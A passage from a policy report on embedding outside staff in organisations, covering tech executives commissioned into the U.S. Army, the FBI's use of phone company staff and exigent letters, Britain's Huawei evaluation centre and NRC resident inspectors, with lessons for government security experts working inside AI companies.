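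*Trading Places*, the fullest outside evaluation, draws on interviews, a roundtable with programme managers and a review of the laws. Among its examples, a Disney executive advised Customs and Border Protection on airport queues, which led to clearer signs and countdown clocks. A Navy employee was at a consulting firm when the pandemic began, and came back knowing how to run a remote team. Managers said the programmes had avoided conflicts of interest, and none could recall losing an official to a host company. That is reassuring about the risk of poaching, but the managers were describing their own programmes, and the hosts included hospitals and consultancies rather than AI companies offering shares worth millions of dollars.

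The Partnership for Public Service found that only some programmes had a formal evaluation process or had to report to Congress, while others just asked participants for their views. It concluded that agencies needed more practical experience before anyone could judge the full potential of exchanges. Some managers found recruiting companies the hardest part, as companies worried about ethics reviews, clearances and losing contracts. Meghan Chu, a Navy employee, found six months too short at a firm where staff were expected to network and find their own work. A security expert would presumably also find six months too short, since it takes time to learn who can get a flaw fixed.

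Congress has since asked for more evidence. The intelligence law requires a way to determine whether exchanges make the agencies more efficient and effective, and the Emerging Technology Observatory notes that the 2024 changes added annual reports by the Director of National Intelligence. The reports would be more useful if they also covered the effect on the host company, because an exchange can make an intelligence officer better at the job without making the company harder to break into.

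### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the U.S. Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. They joined Detachment 201, a new unit in which senior executives would serve part-time as advisers, according to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). The minimum commitment is 112 hours a year, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. That is 14 eight-hour days, close to the minimum for an Industry 100 secondee.

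The executives hold military commissions alongside their company jobs instead of taking part in a talent exchange, so the exchange law's automatic bar on seeing commercially valuable information does not cover them. An executive can advise a general and run a supplier's technology department in the same week, so there is no return to the company that a cooling-off period could regulate.

Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the four executives would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Defense Department, and that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of the possible conflict. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides it interviewed strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had handled it. Several feared that any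 later contract for the executives' companies would look like favouritism. Palantir already had a $759 million Army contract, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the commissioning ceremony. Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, said that the executives would not make purchasing decisions and that favouring a company was not in the Army's interest.

On 1 July the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate the appointments, MeriTalk reported. Its letter pointed out that the executives had kept their industry jobs.

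The Army gave a fuller reply in June 2026, when it commissioned three more executives, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer. A spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). They also file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing vendors.

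This is a much better answer than the 2025 one, and it is essentially section 208 with some added procedure. It does not cover the stage before a purchase, when advisers help decide what the Army needs. The Army says the first four advisers influenced work on industrial investment, autonomous systems and defences against drones. Advice on such subjects can favour a type of product without naming a company, as can advice from vendors' staff at the NCSC.

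Even when the rules prevent conflicts of interest, they can also keep executives from working in their own field. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Sankar, the technology chief of a leading AI contractor, could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist but had been very helpful with managing talent. Miller also credited the group with helping to place software developers in operational units and identify critical munitions supply chains. The Army's announcement gave no details that would let an outsider judge how much the executives contributed, but the Task & Purpose headline *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* suggests that the model appeals to the Navy.

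### Borrowing AI experts in an emergency

A government facing a stolen AI model or an AI-assisted cyber attack might need outside experts within days. LawAI, a research group, concluded in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that American agencies' existing hiring and clearance rules are too slow for this. Even the faster routes into government routinely take three to six months. Agencies can appoint company staff as temporary experts or consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A appointments allow broader work, but provide no way for the company and the government to share a salary.

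Conflict-of-interest law is another obstacle, because many AI experts own shares or options in their employers. They have little reason to sell these for a few weeks of public service, but if they keep them, section 208 may bar them from working on the crisis they were called in to help with. The agency might most want the engineers who built the stolen model, and they would probably have the largest financial stake in the government's response.

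LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance, train in joint exercises and call up for short periods. It also suggests extending the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence, and keeping contractors on retainer. A reserve would reduce delays more than the exchange laws do, because the paperwork would be done before an emergency. Employers might still be reluctant to release people, since an AI company whose model weights had just been copied by attackers would need its best security staff at least as much as the government did.

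## Phone company staff inside the FBI, 2003 to 2007

From 2003 until the end of 2007, employees of American telephone companies worked at desks inside an FBI headquarters unit and looked up customers' call records for its agents. Like Industry 100 secondees, they worked for a company and sat with officials, but they brought access to data as well as expertise, because each had a computer connected to the employer's customer records. Agents were soon getting records without the documents the law required.

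The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General disclosed the practice in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security* (2007). It then interviewed more than 100 current and former FBI employees, as well as the companies' staff, for *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). The names of the three companies are classified, so the published version calls them A, B and C.

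### What the law required

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids phone companies from knowingly giving the government a customer's records, with a few exceptions. The records in this case were toll records, which list both phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

In terrorism and espionage investigations, the FBI could demand toll records with a national security letter. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General told Congress that no court has to approve or review these letters, so the main safeguard is approval inside the FBI. A senior official had to certify in writing that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. The request normally went through the agent's supervisor, a lawyer and two senior managers, although the FBI made the lawyer's review compulsory only in June 2007. In criminal cases, agents could use a grand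 jury subpoena instead.

An emergency exception also let a company volunteer records if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. In March 2006 Congress relaxed the test to a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". Under both versions the company itself had to hold the belief, so its staff needed to know something about the emergency.

### From New York to headquarters

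The arrangement began with the investigation of the September 11 attacks. In early 2002 the FBI's New York office signed a contract that placed a fraud analyst from Company A with the squad tracing the hijackers' calls. At that stage agents still used subpoenas, which they could get quickly and hand to the analyst because several federal prosecutors worked in the same offices.

The prosecutors eventually moved out. In November 2002 agents began giving the analyst an "exigent letter", which said the matter was urgent and a subpoena would follow. One supervisor described the letters as placeholders, and in New York the FBI served the subpoenas afterwards.

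The FBI set up the Communications Analysis Unit at headquarters to study phone records for counterterrorism investigations. The FBI signed contracts with Companies A and C in 2003 and Company B in 2004. Company A's staff filled two desks in the unit's open-plan office, next to the unit chief's room, and the other companies' staff filled one each. Each desk had an FBI computer, an FBI telephone and a separate computer for the company's records. An analyst who had worked in the New York office moved to the unit and told its agents about exigent letters.

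The on-site staff helped the FBI get records faster. They were on call after hours and supplied files that the FBI could load straight into its databases, whereas records from other sources often arrived on paper and had to be retyped. The unit used their help in cases involving terrorist plots, bomb threats and kidnappings. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the FBI had used some of the improperly obtained records to evaluate some of the most serious terrorist threats of recent years.

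### Letters, sticky notes and sneak peeks

The unit's staff issued at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. All but 17 of the letters stated that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to the US Attorney's Office for processing, but in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena. Only 77 letters gave a date range, so the FBI often received records for much longer periods than it would have with a proper request.

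Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, approved the letters because the Company A analyst told him that lawyers had accepted them in New York. He did not find out which lawyers. Three of his supervisory agents told investigators that they had raised concerns with him, and one recalled being told not to change "a single word". Rogers did not remember these conversations.

Company staff then started writing the request letters that they should have been checking. One Company A analyst put an icon on his desktop that produced a letter for an agent to sign, and agents sometimes signed after they already had the records.

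Company B's employee, who had long experience handling subpoenas, refused a letter on his second day. He recalled that the FBI analyst was "stunned". His supervisor at the company told him to supply the records but make sure he got the legal documents later.

The unit's staff also asked for records on more than 3,500 phone numbers without even sending a letter, making the requests by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General could not establish the total because neither the FBI nor the companies had kept consistent records.

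Agents also asked for "sneak peeks", in which a company employee checked whether a number had any calls worth requesting. The employee might describe the pattern of calls or invite the agent over to look at the screen. Company C's employee estimated that he had answered about 300 such requests, nearly half of all the requests he received. A Company A analyst said they came daily. Sneak peeks could save an agent from preparing a national security letter for records that did not exist. However, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2008 that the law barred a company from telling the FBI even whether it served a particular subscriber, unless an exception applied.

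Two other practices went beyond looking up old records. The FBI gave Companies A and C at least 152 "hot numbers" and received information about calls on at least 42 of them without any legal process. It also made "community of interest" requests about a number's calling circle, the details of which remain largely classified. More than 250 national security letters included these requests, often as standard wording in an attachment, and some of the officials who signed the letters did not know they were making them.

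### Reporters' call records

Justice Department rules required the Attorney General's approval before anyone could subpoena a reporter's phone records. The on-site arrangement caused problems complying with this rule in three investigations of leaks to the press.

In the first, an agent asked the unit whether it could retrieve certain records, and said he expected to seek the department's approval before sending a subpoena. A supervisor in the unit sent Company A an exigent letter anyway. The letter covered phone numbers of reporters and offices of *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. There was no emergency, and no subpoena followed. Company A supplied records of 1,627 calls, three of them from the seven months that interested the agent. The records stayed in a database for over three years until the Inspector General's investigators found them. The FBI's director then called the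 editors of both newspapers to express regret.

In the second, a prosecutor copied wording suggested by a Company A analyst into subpoenas without understanding that it could cover reporters' records. Company A did not supply any such records, and the prosecutor sealed the results once he realised the mistake.

The third case best shows the effect of working side by side. An agent had a subpoena for one number and gave a Company A analyst a reporter's mobile number to make the search easier. The analyst found no calls between the two. Worried that he had missed one, he searched the reporter's own records without being asked. A supervisor in the unit then prompted the employees of Companies B and C to search as well. The analyst seems to have been trying to do careful work for a colleague. Someone in the company's ordinary subpoena office would probably have done only what the subpoena required.

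### Why sitting together mattered

Company staff attended the unit's meetings and happy hours. One Company A analyst kept an email folder called "TEAM USA", and one signed messages as though he belonged to the unit. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that these friendships became a problem because the FBI had not properly trained, guided or supervised everyone involved.

The unit's staff had very little training. Investigators interviewed 29 of its employees, and 27 had little or no experience with national security letters. Many of the supervisory agents came from criminal investigations, where people of their rank could sign certain subpoenas for phone records themselves, so signing an exigent letter did not seem odd to them.

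Each side also assumed that the other had checked that the requests were legal. Agents believed that the companies' lawyers had approved the letters, while company staff trusted that the FBI had a real emergency. Company B's employee learned details of the case less than a quarter of the time. An analyst from Company A said that "it wasn't my place to police the police". But the emergency exception depended on what the company believed, so company staff were responsible for checking the requests.

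Most senior managers said they had not known about the letters. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 but did not ask to see a letter until May 2006, two days after investigators interviewed one of the lawyers. That lawyer changed the letters to mention a national security letter instead of a subpoena and let the practice continue. During 2006, senior counterterrorism officials also signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the FBI already held, which the law did not allow.

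Having phone company employees sit with FBI staff made a bad request very easy to make and awkward to refuse. A senior counterterrorism official compared it to having a cash machine in your living room. But this closeness was not the only cause of the abuses. The 2007 review also found misuse of ordinary national security letters, which does not require a company employee in the office.

### The FBI's defence and what it corrected

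The FBI argued that the emergency exception might have covered many of the requests. Some probably did involve emergencies. But the officials who knew the practice best said they had not relied on the exception at the time, and agents had used the letters in cases that were merely important or urgent. Because of poor records, it was impossible to tell with any confidence which requests had involved emergencies.

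After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that companies could have volunteered some of the records without an emergency or any legal process. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed that the law allowed this in certain circumstances, which remain classified. The FBI had never used that authority for the records in question, so the argument does little to excuse the agents' conduct.

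The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called national security letters "indispensable". That is a fair argument for those letters, but the unit's agents were avoiding them. In *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, Caproni (2010), the FBI's general counsel, described exigent letters to Congress as the practice of one headquarters unit. The Inspector General had assessed her performance, among others. Most exigent letters did come from that unit, but investigators identified 76 more signed by FBI staff elsewhere, 58 of them in New York.

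The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007, issued new guidance and began compulsory training. The company employees moved out in December 2007 and January 2008. The general counsel said that the FBI and the companies thought the shared office had been legal and useful, but that both groups had become "too comfortable". FBI officials said that the companies could still respond quickly to emergencies from their own offices, which weakens the case for having placed their staff inside the FBI.

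The FBI also reviewed 4,379 phone numbers from the exigent letters and blanket letters. It kept the records for 3,352, deleted those for 739 and found none for the other 288. The share it kept makes the original requests look better than they were, because reviewers found ordinary legal process, issued before or after the request, for only 1,405 numbers. The FBI justified keeping other records by issuing new national security letters, or by deciding years later that there had been an emergency.

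Justice Department prosecutors declined to charge anyone. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI consider disciplining the people involved, several of whom, including Rogers, had already left. When Fine testified in April 2010, the FBI was still deciding whether to discipline anyone.

### Which safeguards would have caught it

Company staff would have needed a form stating the investigation, the reason, the dates and the name of an authorised official, and an instruction to search nothing until they had it. A rule requiring only written requests would not have been enough, since the exigent letters were written requests and most contained a false statement. The supervisor who requested the reporters' records had no emergency or approval to put on such a form.

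Logs would have helped more. Company C's employee kept one, and his entries marked "no paper" later helped investigators reconstruct the sneak peeks. The FBI did not require its staff to keep copies of the exigent letters, and it could find them for only 235 of the 700 numbers listed in one blanket letter. Company B's employee kept a spreadsheet of the legal documents that the FBI owed him and raised the problem with two successive unit chiefs, but the backlog continued. Someone outside the unit needs to read the log and have the power to cut off access when the paperwork is late.

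Separate legal review was probably the most important missing safeguard, provided that the lawyers looked at actual requests. Before late 2006, the only FBI lawyers who had reviewed the companies' contracts were procurement specialists. Company B's own lawyers, who worked outside the shared office, eventually introduced a simple and useful check. From October 2006, two years after his first refusal, the company's employee stamped each letter with the legal definition of an emergency and gave no records until the FBI requester had initialled it.

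### Protecting a company's own systems

Much of the FBI case does not apply to a government expert who helps an AI company protect its model weights. The phone company staff were there to hand over customer information that the law protected from such disclosure. A security expert would mostly need the company's own information, such as who can copy the weights and which staff accounts show unusual activity, and the company can usually decide for itself whether to share this.

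The two jobs overlap when the suspected attacker is a customer. Suppose the expert recognises a foreign group's methods in the activity of a paying account. The expert would then want to know who owns the account and what else they have typed, and an engineer at the next desk could find out in seconds. That would be a sneak peek, whatever the law allows an official to search directly. The engineer would also find it hard to refuse someone who had spent months helping to keep intruders out, just as familiarity can make an inspector more lenient.

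The company could deny the expert a login to customer data and send every question about a customer to lawyers outside the security team. Even quick questions would need to go to the lawyers, because an agent who asked only whether a number had any calls was already asking for protected information.

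## The Huawei evaluation centre: cleared company staff under government supervision

From November 2010, Huawei paid for a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where British analysts searched the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for security flaws. The analysts were Huawei employees, but they needed the same clearance as an intelligence officer and reported their findings to the British government. Critics feared that they would protect the company that paid them, whereas the phone company staff at the FBI had grown too close to the officials they sat with.

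### Why Britain wanted the equipment examined

In 2003 BT, which ran large parts of Britain's telecoms network, told officials that Huawei was interested in supplying equipment for a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 and began installing the equipment in January 2007. Officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, was "shocked". Officials had known the government could intervene, but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious.

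Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had been an officer in the People's Liberation Army, and Britain suspected China of being one of the main sponsors of cyber espionage. Huawei denied direct links with the Chinese government or military. The Security Service told the committee in 2008 that the Chinese state could, in theory, use flaws in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network.

The software might have contained a way in that someone had hidden on purpose, or a flaw left by careless programming that any attacker could use. Inspection could reduce both risks but not remove them, because the software ran to over a million lines of code and GCHQ said it was "just impossible" to go through that much and be sure of finding everything. Banning Chinese suppliers would not have solved the problem either. The committee thought that probably only Huawei and Sweden's Ericsson could build a complete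 4G system from their own equipment, and that almost any supplier would make parts in China or buy them there.

### How the centre worked

At first BT managed the risk with GCHQ's help. Huawei then won contracts with other British operators, and in 2010 the government suggested a dedicated centre. Huawei agreed to pay for all of it. The company had a commercial motive, because a good record in Britain might persuade other governments to trust it. Even so, GCHQ told the committee that senior Huawei staff had occasionally pushed back to reduce the cost.

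The centre followed a yearly plan. The centre, the operators and the NCSC ranked products by risk, and one of the NCSC's technical directors approved the list. Analysts then examined either a single product or a set of products as an operator had deployed them. They sent their results to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The government created the board in 2014 to supervise the centre.

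In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British, who had come from government, from industry or straight from university. By the end of 2019 it had 39. The director in 2013, a former deputy director of GCHQ, controlled the budget and hiring. No Chinese manager had a say in the technical staff's pay, bonuses or promotion.

Staff needed Developed Vetting. This typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort in the meantime. The government sponsored the clearances, so it could keep out anyone it did not trust. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

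The centre started slowly. Huawei did not begin releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012. Use of the centre was voluntary, and in 2013 only three of the five operators with Huawei products used it.

### The dispute over who should employ the staff

The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that Huawei funded the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned otherwise, it strongly recommended that the staff be GCHQ employees. It argued that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to. If GCHQ could not staff the centre, the committee wanted GCHQ at least to audit the work and the government to help select the staff.

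One of GCHQ's two main reasons for leaving the staff with Huawei was that employees could press the company's engineers in China to write better software, while outside testing firms had too little influence over such a large company. The committee replied that better engineering would not protect Britain from deliberate flaws. It also pointed out that GCHQ had compared Huawei's employees with outside contractors, whereas the committee was proposing to use GCHQ's own staff.

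GCHQ's second reason was that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of defects, which it almost never opened to third parties. The committee noted that "almost never" implied Huawei sometimes did open it, and that its commercial reasons for keeping the database from other companies would not apply to GCHQ.

In July 2013 the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) left the question to a review by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, who reported that December in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Darroch accepted that having Huawei employ the staff appeared to create conflicts of interest, but concluded that it was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers,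 which would complicate access for non-employees. If GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its British customers, taxpayers might also face commercial risks or legal liabilities.

The staff therefore remained Huawei employees, but the government gained more control over them. GCHQ could already veto appointments through vetting. It would now chair the panel that chose senior staff and lead in setting yearly objectives. Darroch also recommended the oversight board and an annual audit of the centre's independence.

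The suppliers' agreements seem to be the government's best argument, because they would have obstructed GCHQ staff as well as contractors. Darroch also found a shortage of people with the right skills for the centre, GCHQ and other departments, so GCHQ might have struggled to fill the posts.

The argument that making the staff Huawei employees gave the centre complete access looks weaker in hindsight, because for years it did not. Darroch had called Huawei's cooperation exemplary, but a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the source code (the human-readable version of the software) for features that British operators had bought. As a result, the centre could not match the code to the installed software when it first tried in 2011. Full code appears to have arrived only from 2017.

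The committee's fear that the staff would go easy on Huawei also proved largely unfounded. They reported hundreds of flaws. A clear test of their loyalties came in 2019, when they found a flaw of national significance. The centre delayed giving Huawei, their employer, the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. But this happened after the reforms that the committee had prompted, and nobody can know whether the staff would have been as frank without them.

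### The oversight board and the independence audit

The head of cyber security at GCHQ chaired the oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members included government officials, the centre's managing director and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The board's reports from 2018 to 2021 were unanimous, so Huawei's executives agreed to publish severe criticism of their company.

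Each year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through money, hiring, purchasing, planning or reporting. They found no major concerns but did find lapses. In 2019, three reports reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them. All three concerned low-impact flaws, and the centre changed its system to prevent a repeat.

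Late deliveries were a more persistent problem. Huawei was supposed to supply hardware within 12 weeks and source code within 30 days. In 2019 it missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of these delays held up an evaluation. In 2020 it was late with six of nine hardware requests. The board said this did not affect the centre's work that year. However, a company that controls the supply of evidence can slow an investigation by delivering it late, even if it never gives its staff an improper order.

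The centre's managing director also depended on a letter from Huawei that delegated power over budgets, staff and purchasing. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one. The delay does not seem to have done any harm, but it shows that the centre's independence from Huawei depended partly on Huawei continuing to delegate these powers.

The board had agreed that the auditors would not judge whether the whole model was appropriate, how good the technical work was, or whether the building and computers were secure, so a good audit result could not resolve the committee's original objection. The NCSC assessed the technical work and repeatedly called it world-class. It was well qualified to judge, but it also ran the risk management programme that included the centre, so it had some interest in a favourable verdict.

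### From sufficient to limited assurance

The board was satisfied in its first report, and a Cabinet Office spokesman told The Register (2015) that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, because the centre's work had exposed problems in how Huawei built its products.

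One problem was that the centre could not show that it had inspected the same software that operators were running. Telecoms equipment runs a binary, a machine-readable file built from source code. If an operator's binary came from different source code, even a perfect inspection in Banbury would reveal little about that operator's network. Analysts therefore tried to build the same binary from the code they had been given. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that its own engineers could not do this reliably.

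The other problem was an old operating system from an outside supplier. Normal support for it would end in 2020, before Huawei planned to stop supporting many of the products that used it. It also had no barriers between programs, so an attacker who broke into one could take over everything else running on the same copy.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes a comparison of two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

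Huawei's own rules also required programmers to use safe functions for handling memory, because attackers often get in through memory-handling mistakes. In one part of the base station's software, about 11% of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe versions. In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function a safe function's name. The board said developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

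The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That is some reassurance about espionage, but any competent attacker could exploit such flaws, and a deliberate flaw would be hard to tell from a mistake in code this untidy.

The board stressed that limited assurance did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before. Operators knew more about the defects than they otherwise would have, and could plan around them. The board doubted whether anyone could manage the risk in the long term. Huawei responded to the 2020 report by calling for all suppliers to face an equally robust evaluation, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. This was self-interested but fair, because the centre examined only Huawei's products and its findings can't show whether a competitor's code was any better.

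### What Huawei repaired

Huawei generally fixed the individual flaws that the centre reported. The HCSEC Oversight Board said that Huawei had dealt with most of them effectively in 2019, and a year later said that it had fixed all those reported in 2020. Huawei was much worse at changing the practices that produced the flaws. In 2010 the government first demanded that Huawei properly control the versions of its code and tools. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on continuing failures, and Huawei rejected the findings. By 2018 the same failures had turned up across its product lines.

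In September 2018 the board asked Huawei for a plan, due in late October, to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei delivered a document that mostly described its existing processes, and it made no substantive progress in the next four weeks. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its software engineering. The NCSC called this a proposed initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". The board was wary because Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement.

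In a 2019 case, Huawei patched security flaws but did not fully fix their cause. The centre had found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, in code that handled data from users. The NCSC required Huawei to patch the flaws, rewrite the code and redesign the product's security. Huawei patched them on time, but in doing so added a command that could switch off other layers of protection. It also updated a significant amount of the code but did not complete the rewrite as required. The product had already been through Huawei's transformation programme.

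Huawei took 18 months to begin replacing the old operating system in British networks after the NCSC raised the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to fix.

The centre could find weaknesses and report them to the government without Huawei's approval, but it could not order a repair. The NCSC could direct a repair in an extreme case, and did so once in 2019, but it did not consider this sustainable. The oversight board had no power over what operators bought, and one operator installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation. Huawei cooperated mainly because it wanted to keep selling equipment.

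An AI company protecting its model weights would have a stronger reason to act than Huawei, because a theft would hurt the company directly, whereas an attack through Huawei's equipment would mostly hurt Huawei's customers. But the AI company might still fix only the flaw that a government expert found and put off a costly change to the way its engineers work.

### The 2020 removal decision and the centre's later years

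The board's findings did not by themselves lead to a ban. In January 2020, after the board had given only limited assurance in two reports, the government still allowed operators to use Huawei equipment under restrictions, one of which was that the centre continue its work.

After the United States tightened its controls in May 2020 on foreign-made products that depend on American technology, the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some Huawei products, and advised operators to stop buying them. On 14 July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

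The sanctions also made it harder for the centre to obtain some testing tools and equipment, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on an American trade blacklist. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. Huawei remained the indirect parent, and the controls on its influence still applied.

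The centre had 39 staff at both the start and the end of 2020. It produced 30 reports that year despite the pandemic, which kept many analysts out of the secure building where they had to do their core work. The HCSEC Oversight Board again found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering. It also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

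The board expected operators to submit far fewer new products. In June 2021 it reported that Huawei had confirmed the centre would keep running on the existing model for the rest of the year. The NCSC still considered the centre's work essential because operators had not yet removed the equipment, which still had to be checked for flaws.

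## Resident nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

American nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work inside the companies they check, as Britain's Huawei analysts did. The Huawei analysts could report a flaw to the government but could not order the company to fix it, whereas the agencies that send the American inspectors and examiners can take action against a company that leaves a serious problem unfixed. The United States has run both systems for decades, so they offer more evidence than newer schemes about what happens to officials who spend years inside the companies they check.

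### From visiting inspectors to residents

The NRC's inspectors used to travel to reactors from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time at the sites they covered and the rest in the office, preparing for inspections and evaluating them, according to the federal audit reproduced in LegiStorm's *Is It Working*. In June 1974 officials began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved near four reactor sites to cover them. The commissioners approved resident inspectors after a 1977 study of the trial, and first assigned them to 20 sites.

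The NRC's full resident inspector programme dates from 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC now generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. It had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, some of them at fuel plants and construction sites.

The extra hours are the best evidence in favour of residents. Suppose a backup pump fails a test one day and passes the next. A resident can watch the second test and ask the mechanic why the first one failed, while an inspector who visits a month later can read the repair record, if the plant kept a good one. Residents also make the agency's first assessment when something goes wrong at a plant. Employees can bring safety allegations to them directly, which is easier with someone they see every day than with a stranger from a regional office.

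These are good reasons to expect residents to catch more than visitors, but they do not show how much more. The NRC describes what its residents do but gives no count of the faults they found that visitors would have missed. Such a count would be hard to make, because operators often correct a problem as soon as a resident points it out, and nobody can know whether it would have caused an accident.

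### A week at a nuclear plant

A resident spends much of the week watching other people's ordinary work. The resident might read the operators' logbook in the control room, walk through part of the plant, or watch a safety test or the repair of an important component. Residents also check the plant's own list of past problems to see whether staff fixed them. This last task is probably the closest to what a security expert would do in an AI company, where a report of a weakness may sit in a queue for months after everyone has agreed that it matters.

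A reactor runs day and night, but two residents working 40 hours each would be present for less than half of the 168 hours in a week, even if they never overlapped. Residents therefore do some inspections at night and on weekends. The NRC (2026) instructs residents at fuel facilities to spread these visits over different days and working conditions, including the hours between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

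According to FindLaw, the regulation that gives residents access, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, also requires a reactor's operator to make sure that its employees and contractors do not tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The operator must also provide office space. Inspectors must still show identification and follow the same security, radiation and personal safety rules as employees.

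Those rules can slow an inspector down. Legal guidance from the NRC records the view that a plant might have to call in an escort if an inspector arrived at night and wanted to see an area where nobody was working, and that this "minor delay" would not break the regulation. The delay would matter far more to an inspector checking whether a night guard was awake than to one checking for a corroded pipe. The agency's lawyers provided guidance on the meaning of "immediate unfettered access" because regional offices were concerned about it.

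One legal objection to the access rule was that it allowed searches without a warrant, which the US Fourth Amendment restricts. The NRC answered that every company with a licence or construction permit had consented to lawful inspections in advance. It also rejected a restriction meant to protect commercial secrets, saying that federal employees must keep such information confidential and that staff check inspection reports for it before publication. To get the same access to an AI company, a government would need either a licence that made access a condition or a new law.

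### Keeping a distance from the plant's staff

Residents usually live near the plant, so they may meet its engineers at the supermarket or the school gate. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must tell their managers about any existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors, which is sensible because some residents used to work in the nuclear industry. By contrast, some FBI agents and phone company staff went to happy hours together.

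Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that binds officials on personnel exchanges, also covers residents' financial ties. An inspector who owned shares in the plant's operator could not decide whether the operator had broken a rule.

No resident inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years. The limit is a compromise, since an inspector needs time to learn how a plant works but may come to accept its bad practices. In a paper on the seven-year policy, the NRC (1997) said it wanted an "appropriate balance" between objectivity and experience, and its staff were considering how to assess the effects of the longer stay.

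Residents at fuel facilities must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. The NRC requires this to make them more objective, and a week seems a small amount of time to spend on it. An inspector who has spent four years at one plant may think a cluttered control room is normal until they see a tidy one. When a resident leaves, the replacement typically overlaps with them for about three months, so the agency keeps some of what the old inspector knew.

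Frequent moves make the job less attractive, particularly to people with families. The NRC tracks recruitment and retention using indicators described in its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024). A programme for AI companies would find it even harder to recruit and keep inspectors, because they could earn far more by joining the companies they inspected.

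### Examiners inside the largest banks

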